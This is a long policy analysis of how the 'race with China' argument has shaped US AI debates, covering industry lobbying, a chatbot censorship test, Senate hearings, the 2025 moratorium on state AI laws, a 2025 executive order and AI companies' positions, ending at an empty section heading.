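In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill because the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". People who argue this way often assume that Chinese companies can do what they like with personal data. AI Now replies that China had substantial data protection law by then, though the analysts it cites do not think that the law is sufficient or that Beijing enforces it reliably.

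Sandberg's comparison also became less accurate over time. In late 2020 the Chinese government began a crackdown that wiped $1.1 trillion off its technology sector, according to *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank Third Way. Beijing was doing to Alibaba and Tencent roughly what Facebook had said would give China the advantage if done to American companies.

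AI Now is less thorough about the lobbyists' narrower claims, which it lists without answering each one. The industry paper argued that one bill would restrict mergers by American companies while leaving foreign rivals free to buy any company they liked, and that another could force companies to share data with foreign entities. These claims are about the text of the bills, so a reader can check them regardless of who paid for the paper.

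Neither the four bills nor the privacy bill became law. It is hard to say how much the China argument contributed. The privacy bill also faced a dispute over whether it should override California's privacy law.

The claim about public money applies to the NSCAI too. Its commissioners had warned that a handful of companies dominated AI and proposed a national research cloud that would give academics and start-ups computing power. AI Now points out that the government would in practice have to rent the cloud from the companies whose dominance it was meant to reduce. Two of the commissioners, Jassy and Catz, worked for companies that sold cloud computing.

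### The American Edge Project's test of chatbots

The American Edge Project, an advocacy group, began in late 2019 with a single $4 million donation from Facebook, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook secretly funded campaign to kill anti-Big Tech legislation*. Donations from the company, now called Meta, reached $38 million over two fiscal years. The group then received another $47.5 million from a source it has not disclosed, the newsletter Transformer reported in *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*.

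Early on, the group campaigned against antitrust legislation. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that the group had given grants to eight of its 24 member organisations and commissioned polls that its advisers then quoted in op-eds. It often argued that regulating technology companies would leave the United States either copying China or dominated by it. A small-business group with the same message, the Connected Commerce Council, ran Facebook advertisements that asked, "Should Washington adopt Chinese-style economic policies?" People who clicked "No" landed on a petition against antitrust legislation. This reverses the resemblance argument by claiming that the rules themselves would make America like China.

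By 2024 the American Edge Project had moved on to AI. Between February and June it spent at least $150,000 on more than 150 Facebook advertisements, one of which called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". In December it published *Democratic vs. Authoritarian AI Models*, a test of Chinese and American chatbots.

The testers compared three Chinese models (Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Zhipu AI's ChatGLM-4) with three American ones (Grok 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and ChatGPT). They asked all six the same questions about Tiananmen Square, the Uyghurs, human rights, China's role in spreading authoritarian government, Taiwan, and criticism of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When a model refused or answered vaguely, they reworded the question slightly and asked again. They kept screenshots or recordings.

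Hunyuan twice refused to discuss Tiananmen and then answered that "no one was killed". ChatGLM produced ten criticisms of Biden and none of Xi. The American models gave detailed answers throughout, including lists of the United Nations' criticisms of the United States. Those lists matter because most of the other questions concerned only China and could not have shown an American model protecting its own government.

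The basic finding is sound. Chinese regulations require chatbots to promote "core socialist values", and journalists at the BBC and Bloomberg had already encountered the same refusals. But the test is weak as a measurement. The testers chose questions likely to provoke censorship, did not report how many times they asked each one, and gave no scores. They sometimes summarised the American answers instead of printing them.

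They also paid little attention to where the censorship happens. Qwen listed six ways in which China helps other governments "strengthen authoritarian control". ChatGLM several times wrote part of an answer that then vanished from the screen, which suggests a filter running on the website, separate from the model. Such a filter would not affect someone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer. Hunyuan's false account of Tiananmen looks more like something the model learned in training, which would remain in a downloaded copy. American Edge needed to know which kind of censorship it had found, because it warned that China's open models are a "Trojan horse" for the party's values.

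American Edge's recommendations included "light-touch" regulation and no export restrictions on American models, "especially open-source ones". Meta's Llama was the American open model in the test. The test measured censorship, so it could not show that rules at home slow American developers. On that point, American Edge offered little beyond a count of 743 AI-related bills in 2024 and complaints about the European Union.

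Other parts of the document weaken its conclusion. American Edge wrote that Chinese developers work under "strict government regulatory oversight", but also reported that an Alibaba coding model had beaten leading OpenAI and Anthropic systems on key benchmarks at about a twentieth of GPT-4's price. A defender could reply, probably correctly, that censorship rules change what a chatbot may discuss but have little effect on how fast engineers improve it. In that case, "regulation" is too broad a word for the conclusion.

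### Scale AI's advertisement

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI developers and had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. A QR code in the ad linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

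The advertisement opens Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation of how the industry has used the race with China since 2017. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Palantir, whose chief executive has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The investigation also cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people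 across most kinds of work. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Several China specialists told Transformer that the premise of a race with China to AGI is wrong. Beijing's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only as something to "explore". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the party's leaders have long asked what AI can do for their economic and political goals five years ahead.

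This is a strong objection to the claim that China is sprinting for AGI to seize lasting power. It is a weaker objection to the claim that China is close behind, because a government that mainly wants AI in its factories can still end up with companies near the frontier.

Transformer also discloses an interest of its own. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's policy of keeping advanced chips from China. The funder behind Transformer's investigation into the race argument therefore also helped to spread one version of that argument.

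### The Senate's oversight hearings

Companies also made the case in person. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight, about 15 hours in all, that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, usually about three lines long, into themes.

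Industry witnesses, and then senators, repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building technology that carries American values. Leach calls this last idea "AI nationalism". Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, worried that China was making AI "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party" and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. Rijul Gupta, who ran the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place" and recommended the American "market-driven approach".

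Gupta's warning makes the same kind of argument as the petition against "Chinese-style economic policies". Zuckerberg's testimony presented China as dangerous because it regulates too little, while Gupta's presented it as dangerous because it regulates too much. Both descriptions could be true of different rules, since Beijing is strict about political speech and has often been lenient about companies' use of cameras. A senator therefore can't tell which lesson to draw from hearing only that China is the danger.

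Leach argues that AI nationalism closes off criticism, but the study only partly supports this. One person did the coding, and the paper doesn't count how often each theme appeared. It says in one place that ten of 16 witnesses came from industry, but elsewhere puts the total at 21. Some of the quotations fit the label "AI nationalism" only loosely. William Dally of Nvidia, for example, spoke of balancing security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead", a trade-off that most critics of the industry would also recognise. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that senators took up the industry's language and often dropped its qualifications.

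### The arms race in Congress in 2026

In January 2026 Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, complained that the phrase "we've got to win the AI race with China" was now "commonplace", and asked what strategies came with it. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, from April, shows how many policies the phrase was being used to support. The last column of the table below gives the further claim that each policy depends on.

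| Measure | Who tied it to the race | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Less regulation of AI companies | The Trump administration's 2025 action plan | Existing rules are slowing developers |
| Faster permits for broadband | Brett Guthrie, Republican | Permits are delaying networks that AI needs |
| Environmental waivers for mineral refineries | Guthrie | Environmental rules, more than cost, keep refineries from opening |
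| More coal production | Andy Barr, Republican | Data centres are short of power, and coal can supply it soon enough |
| Stricter limits on chip sales to China | Gregory Meeks, Democrat | China cannot make or smuggle enough chips |

Each of these further claims is a factual question with its own experts, and invoking China doesn't settle any of them. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use the story "to unlock" policies that Congress should judge on their merits. One of his examples was preemption, in which a federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. Guthrie did acknowledge the other danger, saying "We don't want to just do what China does" while making his case for faster permits.

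### Motives and imagery

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." There is plenty of evidence for the suspicion that the race argument serves whoever is paying for it, including Meta's advocacy group and Scale AI's defence work.

Nvidia and Anthropic both say the United States must stay ahead of China, but they want opposite policies on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by selling them widely. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls on those sales. The sponsors' interests explain these recommendations better than they explain the shared premise, which suggests that the premise is more than a sales pitch.

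A speaker with a financial interest can still be right. Meta paid for American Edge, but Chinese chatbots do censor Tiananmen. The measured gap between American and Chinese models is a matter of months, whether or not Scale AI profits from saying so. A sponsor's interest should make listeners check more closely whether the premise supports the policy, because the sponsor gains from the policy.

Bodies outside the industry have reached similar views. *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025), a report from the congressionally funded National Endowment for Democracy, warned that China's advances in AI and other data technologies could help it export authoritarian government. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover" on AGI. These are reasonable answers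 to the charge that the industry invented the rivalry, but they give little support to the claim that domestic rules are the obstacle, since the endowment was writing about repression and Kuiken was promoting a national project to build AGI. The Center for a New American Security is a weaker example of an independent body, because its donors have included technology companies and defence contractors.

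Some think tanks have used the same contrast to ask for more rules. CNAS (2020) proposed that the United States counter authoritarian technology by leading on privacy. Third Way called a predictable legal system one of America's "great unsung assets" in the race and urged Congress to adopt "meaningful guardrails". It argued that investors fear arbitrary crackdowns like Beijing's more than stable laws.

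A different criticism is that the race argument revives the "Yellow Peril", the racist fear, widespread in the West from the late nineteenth century, that masses of Asians would overrun white civilisation. Nitze made much the same argument about the Soviet Union during the Cold War, which is some evidence that this fear does not fully explain the race argument. Cruz named Russia alongside China in 2016, and a 2021 American Edge advertisement showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Claims about how the Chinese Communist Party uses cameras and police databases concern a government and can be checked.

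The charge has more force when writers make claims about the Chinese people rather than their government. Third Way, while arguing for guardrails, wrote that Chinese people accept mass data collection partly because of "deep-seated cultural values of collectivism", which it traced to Confucian ethics. It cited a survey in which 38 percent of Chinese respondents wanted more cameras in their community and 39 percent wanted the same number. People in a one-party state have reasons to answer such questions carefully. AI Now calls the idea that Chinese society cares less about privacy "loosely backed", and points to Chinese consumers and workers who have resisted face recognition in public spaces and at the gates of their housing estates.

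## The attempt to block state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, a form of preemption. They argued that American companies would otherwise struggle to compete with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal, but the idea returned within months, first in a presidential order and then in new bills.

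### The hearing of May 2025

On 8 May 2025 Ted Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, questioned executives from OpenAI, the chipmaker AMD, the data-centre company CoreWeave and Microsoft. "America has to beat China in the AI race," he told them, according to the committee's official transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). But he warned against following Europe's example. He said the American and European economies had been about the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now more than 50 percent larger, and credited technology and shale oil and gas for the difference. He said regulation had held European technology back, and blamed Joe Biden's AI policy for encouraging American states to adopt similar rules.

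Cruz cited China as the reason to hurry and Europe as evidence that regulation slows development. The European evidence is weak for AI, because the EU's first AI bans had taken effect only three months earlier and cannot explain a gap with the United States that opened over three decades. As a precedent for restraining the states, he cited a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, which he described as lasting ten years. Congress first set it at three years and kept renewing it, and it left states free to make other rules for online business.

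The senior Democrat on the committee, Maria Cantwell of Washington state, did not dispute that the United States was in a race. "I am all for winning," she said. She wanted federal research money, chip factories, more electricity and technical standards agreed with other democracies, so that the United States would not face "another Huawei", the Chinese company whose telecoms equipment the country had later tried to remove. She thought standards would help companies move faster. Cruz replied later in the hearing that the word "standards" was often code for regulation.

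Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked senators to regulate AI two years earlier. Since then, Axios (2025) reported, the mood on Capitol Hill had swung towards "scant, if any, regulation". In his written testimony, Altman called for American-led AI "built on democratic values" to prevail over authoritarian AI. When Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked about state laws, he said it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". He told Cruz that requiring prior government approval would be "disastrous". Yet when Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework.

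Very little of the testimony showed that state laws were slowing anyone down. Altman's concrete example was the EU, where a long pre-release process delays OpenAI's new features. That holds up European customers but does not slow OpenAI's engineers. Brad Smith of Microsoft said the company's worst permitting problem in the United States was a federal wetlands permit, which often took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits took six to nine months. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked each witness for five words on what they needed from government to win. They mentioned electricians, AI education, easier construction, supply chains and "sensible policy", but not state AI laws. The closest to direct evidence came from Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, who feared that an expensive data centre could end up trapped in a state whose rules prevented its full use.

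Smith also gave a reason to think that having no rules could reduce American influence. Congress never passed a national privacy law, he said, while Europe passed two, so most sizeable American companies now follow European privacy rules at home because that is more efficient. He was answering Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, who expected American models to carry American values on privacy and free speech abroad and concluded that the country should adopt standards soon. Cruz argued from the same rivalry but disagreed with Young about what it required.

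OpenAI had argued that American developers needed broad rights to train on copyrighted work because Chinese developers would have "unfettered access to data". Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Altman in writing whether he was suggesting that the United States adopt an approach to intellectual property "more akin to that of China". She was using the resemblance argument against a company that had invoked the race with China. Altman avoided the comparison and replied that existing American law, including the fair use doctrine, had served the country well.

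Cruz finished by asking whether the witnesses would support "a 10-year learning period" for state regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one light federal approach sounded great. The others broadly agreed.

### Ten years without state rules

Six days later a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium, and two weeks after the hearing the House passed it as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The first version would have barred states from doing almost anything to regulate AI. Lawmakers had drafted no federal rules to replace the state ones.

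The moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most legislation needs 60 votes. Everything in such a bill must concern federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws does not, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal funding. According to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025), he first made compliance a condition for states to receive their shares of a $42 billion programme to extend broadband internet. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, asked him to rewrite this, and he offered access to a new $500 million fund instead. Cantwell said the new wording still put the whole $42 billion at risk. Under either version, a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money, which would have been a hard choice for states with many homes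 still offline.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the plan as "required to stay ahead of our adversaries" and said the bill would create a single national standard, though it would have suspended state standards and left Congress to write a national one later. Daniel Castro, who had joked that San Francisco's face recognition ban would turn the city into Cuba, said the United States was in a race with China and should not "shackle its AI companies with a patchwork of conflicting state regulations".

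Neither man explained how a state law in Colorado, for example, would help an authoritarian government. Cruz made the connection most fully a year later, on his podcast in June 2026. Whichever country wins, he said, "their values will suffuse AI", and if the world adopts Chinese AI it will get Chinese surveillance, propaganda and "social control", as Townhall (2026) reported. For state laws to lead to that, they would have to slow American developers enough for China to overtake them, other countries would have to switch to Chinese products as a result, and those products would have to spread the Chinese government's practices. The last step is plausible for censorship but much less so for surveillance, which depends on what the government that buys a system does with it.

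### The failed compromise and the vote

On the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated with Blackburn, one of four Republican senators who had openly opposed the moratorium. They agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt some laws that protect children online or people's names, images and voices. The second exemption was meant for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the Nashville music industry had promoted to stop AI from copying singers without their consent.

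Critics pointed out that states could still lose the power to enforce even an exempted rule if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, warned that barring states from burdening AI might lead to many lawsuits and a different patchwork of state rules. Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

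Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than a day after making it and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to delete the whole provision. Senators voted on it after four in the morning on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that outside interests had killed it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that he then named China among those who had "hated the moratorium", along with Democratic Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups". He left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had campaigned against it. The American Edge Project had used the same kind of argument in 2024, when it called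 AI regulation "pro-China legislation". This argument turns a rivalry between countries into an accusation against domestic opponents, without addressing whether their objections are right.

### What opponents argued

The opponents talked mostly about people whom state laws already protected. On the Senate floor, Blackburn said Congress had failed to legislate on problems including online privacy and deepfakes (AI imitations of a real person's voice or face). "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," she said. In a written statement, reproduced in Hendrix (2025), *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she warned that technology companies could go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". The word "conservatives" was aimed at Republicans who believed that social media companies had suppressed their views during the pandemic.

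Letters from outside Congress made similar points:

- Forty state attorneys general said the moratorium would destroy reasonable efforts to prevent "known harms".
- More than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, wrote about deepfake scams and discrimination by algorithms.
- Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

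Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also objected, and Sanders treated the question as a states' rights issue. Cantwell often pointed out that the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress were on the same side.

The resemblance argument played almost no part. Blackburn had used it in her question about copyright in May, but on the floor in July she spoke about children and entertainers. Opponents could have said that unregulated scoring and surveillance would make America more like China, and some of the state laws at stake would have suited that argument. They probably didn't need it, because a mother whose son has died gives a more immediate reason for a law than a comparison with a foreign government does, and a senator can defend state authority without knowing anything about China. The coalition behind San Francisco's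 face recognition ban had also won with arguments about local harms.

The moratorium's opponents did not rebut the race argument either. Cantwell rejected the moratorium but accepted the aim of U.S. leadership in AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said the result would let Congress work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI while still protecting consumers".

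### How much the 99–1 vote proves

The margin exaggerates the opposition. By four in the morning the compromise had collapsed, Cruz had given up, and Republican leaders wanted to finish the budget bill, which passed later that day only because the vice president broke a tie. The moratorium's supporters had nothing to lose by voting to delete it, so their votes are weak evidence of what they thought. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that fought the moratorium, said that hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Cruz claimed that the five-year version would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, but the Senate never voted on that version, so nobody can check his claim. The one vote for the moratorium is also ambiguous, since Tillis, who cast it, opposed the wider budget bill.

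The vote is also not evidence that senators doubted the race with China or doubted that state laws slow developers. Blackburn did not oppose preemption, but she wanted Congress to pass children's safety and privacy laws first, and such laws could override state ones. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology told StateScoop that he might have supported some preemption as part of a substantive federal standard.

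The moratorium had the support of the president and leading AI companies, and the procedure used required only a simple majority. Its supporters could also cite the threat of China. They still could not hold together enough Republicans to suspend state protections in return for a promise of federal ones.

The race argument had much more influence on what Congress discussed. Within two weeks of Cruz's question about a "learning period", the House had passed a ten-year ban, and Senate Republicans then rewrote the proposal several times to save it. The argument was not the only cause, because many Republicans dislike regulation anyway and the companies had their own reasons to want fewer state rules. But it gave both a national-security case for a measure that would otherwise have looked like a favour to the industry.

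### The executive order of December 2025

By November 2025 Republicans were circulating preemption language again, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same goal without a vote. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by saying that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", though it does not name China. To win, Trump wrote, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

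Trump gave three objections to state laws, and only the first has much to do with speed. It was that the laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes, which he thought especially hard on start-ups. The other two do not depend on competition with China. He objected that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and that some regulate business beyond their borders.

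A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump instructed federal officials to put pressure on the states:

1. The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The commerce secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
3. States on that list were to lose access to part of their broadband money, the part not spent on building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
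4. Other agencies were to consider making some grants depend on states not passing or enforcing such laws.
5. Two federal regulators were to consider whether federal rules on disclosure and deception already override some state laws, or should.

The Senate had removed the threat to broadband money five months earlier, but the order revived it. Trump also told his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The child safety exemption addressed the most effective complaint against the moratorium, but it applied only to the proposed law. The order did not exempt child safety laws from the task force's lawsuits.

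The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, has contested each federal attempt at preemption since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that in late November EPIC was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency has the power to preempt state AI laws.

### Hawley's question

In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology, a subject on which most senators agree. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used it to question the purpose of the AI race with China. "Will it do us any good to beat China," he asked, if AI companies put millions of Americans out of work, take everyone's data and destroy the country's intellectual property system? According to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing*,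 he suggested that the companies' goals might be "every bit as nefarious" as those of their foreign rivals, and said that Americans would never let a foreign company pursue such goals.

Hawley was attacking the assumption, rarely stated by people who make the race argument, that a victory for American AI companies is a victory for Americans. Schatz had come close to the same criticism in 2025, when he told Altman that the country needed to understand "what we are racing for". Hawley's criticism is harder to dismiss because he listed the damage.

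Hawley's argument has a weakness, though, because some of the harms he feared would also follow from losing. If Chinese companies led, their systems could displace the same American workers, and Congress would have less power over the firms responsible. Cruz made roughly this reply on his podcast two months later. He said technology companies had been "bad actors from almost the very beginning", but he would rather take on their excesses than a communist government. That preference is reasonable, but it fits poorly with his moratorium, because the state laws he had wanted to suspend were among the main tools Americans had for taking on those excesses.

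Helen Toner, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the April hearing that staying ahead of China was important. But she warned that AI companies are "deadly serious" about building machines that outperform people at everything, and just as serious when they say they may not be able to control them. With so little government involvement, she said, the winner of a race between the two countries "is AI". Toner was describing loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced system. If that happened, it would not matter which country had won the race.

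### The bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal AI law. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, the 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

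The successive attempts show how far supporters of preemption had moved:

| Attempt | Length | State rules affected | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Ten years | Nearly all AI rules | Direct ban |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Ten years | AI rules generally | Loss of federal funds |
| Cruz and Blackburn's deal, June 2025 | Five years | AI rules, with exceptions for children and likenesses | Loss of federal funds |
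| Executive order, December 2025 | Until a national standard exists | Laws that officials judge onerous | Lawsuits and loss of federal funds |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Three years | Laws on AI development | Preemption, with federal audits |

The 2026 draft came much closer to the federal standard Null had asked for in exchange for the state ones. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Invoking China could bring two parties to the same draft, but it could not settle how strict the audits should be or which state laws to give up in exchange for them.

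Congress could instead make federal rules a national minimum and let states add further protections. People who worried in 2025 about losing state protections would get most of what they asked for. But companies would still have to follow different requirements in different states, the problem Cruz and Altman had wanted Congress to solve.

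## What AI companies say about democratic and authoritarian AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir all say that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about what that justifies at home. OpenAI cited the rivalry when it asked the White House for lighter rules and more infrastructure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule against copying the rival. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that Americans should accept the dangers of surveillance because a Chinese lead would be worse for them.

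### OpenAI's requests

In July 2024 Sam Altman wrote in The Washington Post that control of AI was the "urgent question of our time", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024). He wanted companies and governments to help "democratic AI" beat "authoritarian AI" by improving security at AI companies, building many more data centres and power plants, setting clear rules for exporting chips and AI systems, and developing international norms, which he thought would require talking to China.

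The first three follow fairly well from the rivalry, since a lead is of little use if spies can copy the technology behind it. The fourth is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Altman presented a choice between two futures, one led by the United States and its allies and one by authoritarian governments, but then allowed for a third in which the two sides write some of the rules together.

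That nuance had mostly disappeared by March 2025, when OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI wrote that American AI "built on democratic principles" should prevail over the "autocratic, authoritarian" AI of the Chinese Communist Party. It used this argument to ask for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, freedom to train on copyrighted work, and relief from state AI laws.

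The case for building data centres is the strongest. Leading Chinese developers name scarce computing power as a chief constraint, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), so adding computing power in America should extend the American lead. But the same argument supports adding it in any country, whatever the form of government. Amodei has pointed out that companies from democracies are building large data centres in less democratic countries, whose governments could seize them.

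More AI in government would help the country use what its companies build, and it would also make the government a bigger customer of OpenAI. The contrast with autocracy would then depend on what the agencies do with the software, since a welfare office and a secret police force can both adopt AI quickly.

The copyright request depends on the claims that courts are about to stop American companies from training on protected work, and that losing this work would set the companies back by more than the cost of paying for it. Altman weakened the first claim two months later, when he told Senator Blackburn that existing law had served the country well. Even if both claims are true, they could instead justify government help with paying for licences. Governments normally pay for what they need for national security, but OpenAI was asking writers and artists to supply their work for free.

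Relief from state laws would help only if those laws were slowing frontier developers. In March 2025 almost no state law was doing so, because California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, the safety-testing bill, the year before. California and New York have since passed safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which exempt companies with under $500 million in annual revenue. When critics said that such laws would give China the lead, Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that selling China advanced chips was the real danger.

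OpenAI later changed its mind. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that by September 2026 OpenAI supported both laws and had endorsed four more California bills. He says it reconsidered some of the bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. Chinese models were still only months behind, as they had been in 2025. If a close rival was a good reason to suspend state laws then, it still was in 2026, so the rivalry probably never decided OpenAI's position.

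OpenAI also left unclear what makes an AI system democratic. The word could describe a model built by a company in a democracy, or a model whose rules voters can change through the people they elect. The argument in OpenAI's submission required only the first meaning, but most of the word's appeal comes from the second. In 2026 Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, and asked for "democratically accountable standards" to replace them. By that account, American AI in 2025 was democratic mainly in the first sense.

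### Anthropic's coalition of democracies

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and science, but it includes a plan for dealing with authoritarian states. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and limiting rivals' access to chips. The coalition would offer AI's benefits to countries that sided with it and confront the others with a stronger military. Amodei called this the "entente strategy" and credited it to a draft from RAND.

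The plan makes sense only if a modest lead can become decisive. Amodei's "powerful AI" would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at once, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each generation could help build the next, so the leading country might widen its lead. Politicians who make the race argument usually leave out this explanation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The measured American lead is seven or eight months, so the comparison would apply only if the gap grew to several times its present size.

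Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, replied to Amodei's 2024 essay in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. If the United States races China to AGI, Tegmark wrote, "the only winners will be machines". They disagree about whether the coalition could control the systems that gave it the lead. Amodei does not claim that it certainly could. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*), he lists AI that acts against its makers first among five risks. He also admits a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian countries. He proposes to deny China chips and then "spend" the extra time on safety. That would work if companies did use the time that way, but they also compete with one another, so he wants a common legal framework to hold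 them to it.

The left-wing magazine Current Affairs made a different criticism in an article reposted as *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*. The writer objected to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and thought the useful question was whether a state is aggressive towards others. The writer said the United States had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. The writer also said Amodei had ignored the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like preparation for attack and its rival arms in response.

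The point about the security dilemma is good, and Beijing's reaction to Amodei later in 2026 supported it. Separating aggression from autocracy is less convincing. Amodei worries that AI could remove a ruler's dependence on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and a government free of that restraint at home has fewer reasons to be cautious abroad. The people it rules also matter in their own right. Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI and have no say in what it does.

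In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the coalition require its members to reject the use of AI for repression and adopt safeguards at home. Countries "less naturally aligned" with democracies could join if they met the standards. This moves the test from what kind of government a country has to what it does with AI. It also gives the combined argument an enforcement mechanism that Slotkin and Schumer never offered, because a democracy that spied on its own people could in principle lose access to the coalition's chips. However, it is hard to imagine other members expelling the United States, since it supplies many of those chips.

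### The rule against resembling adversaries

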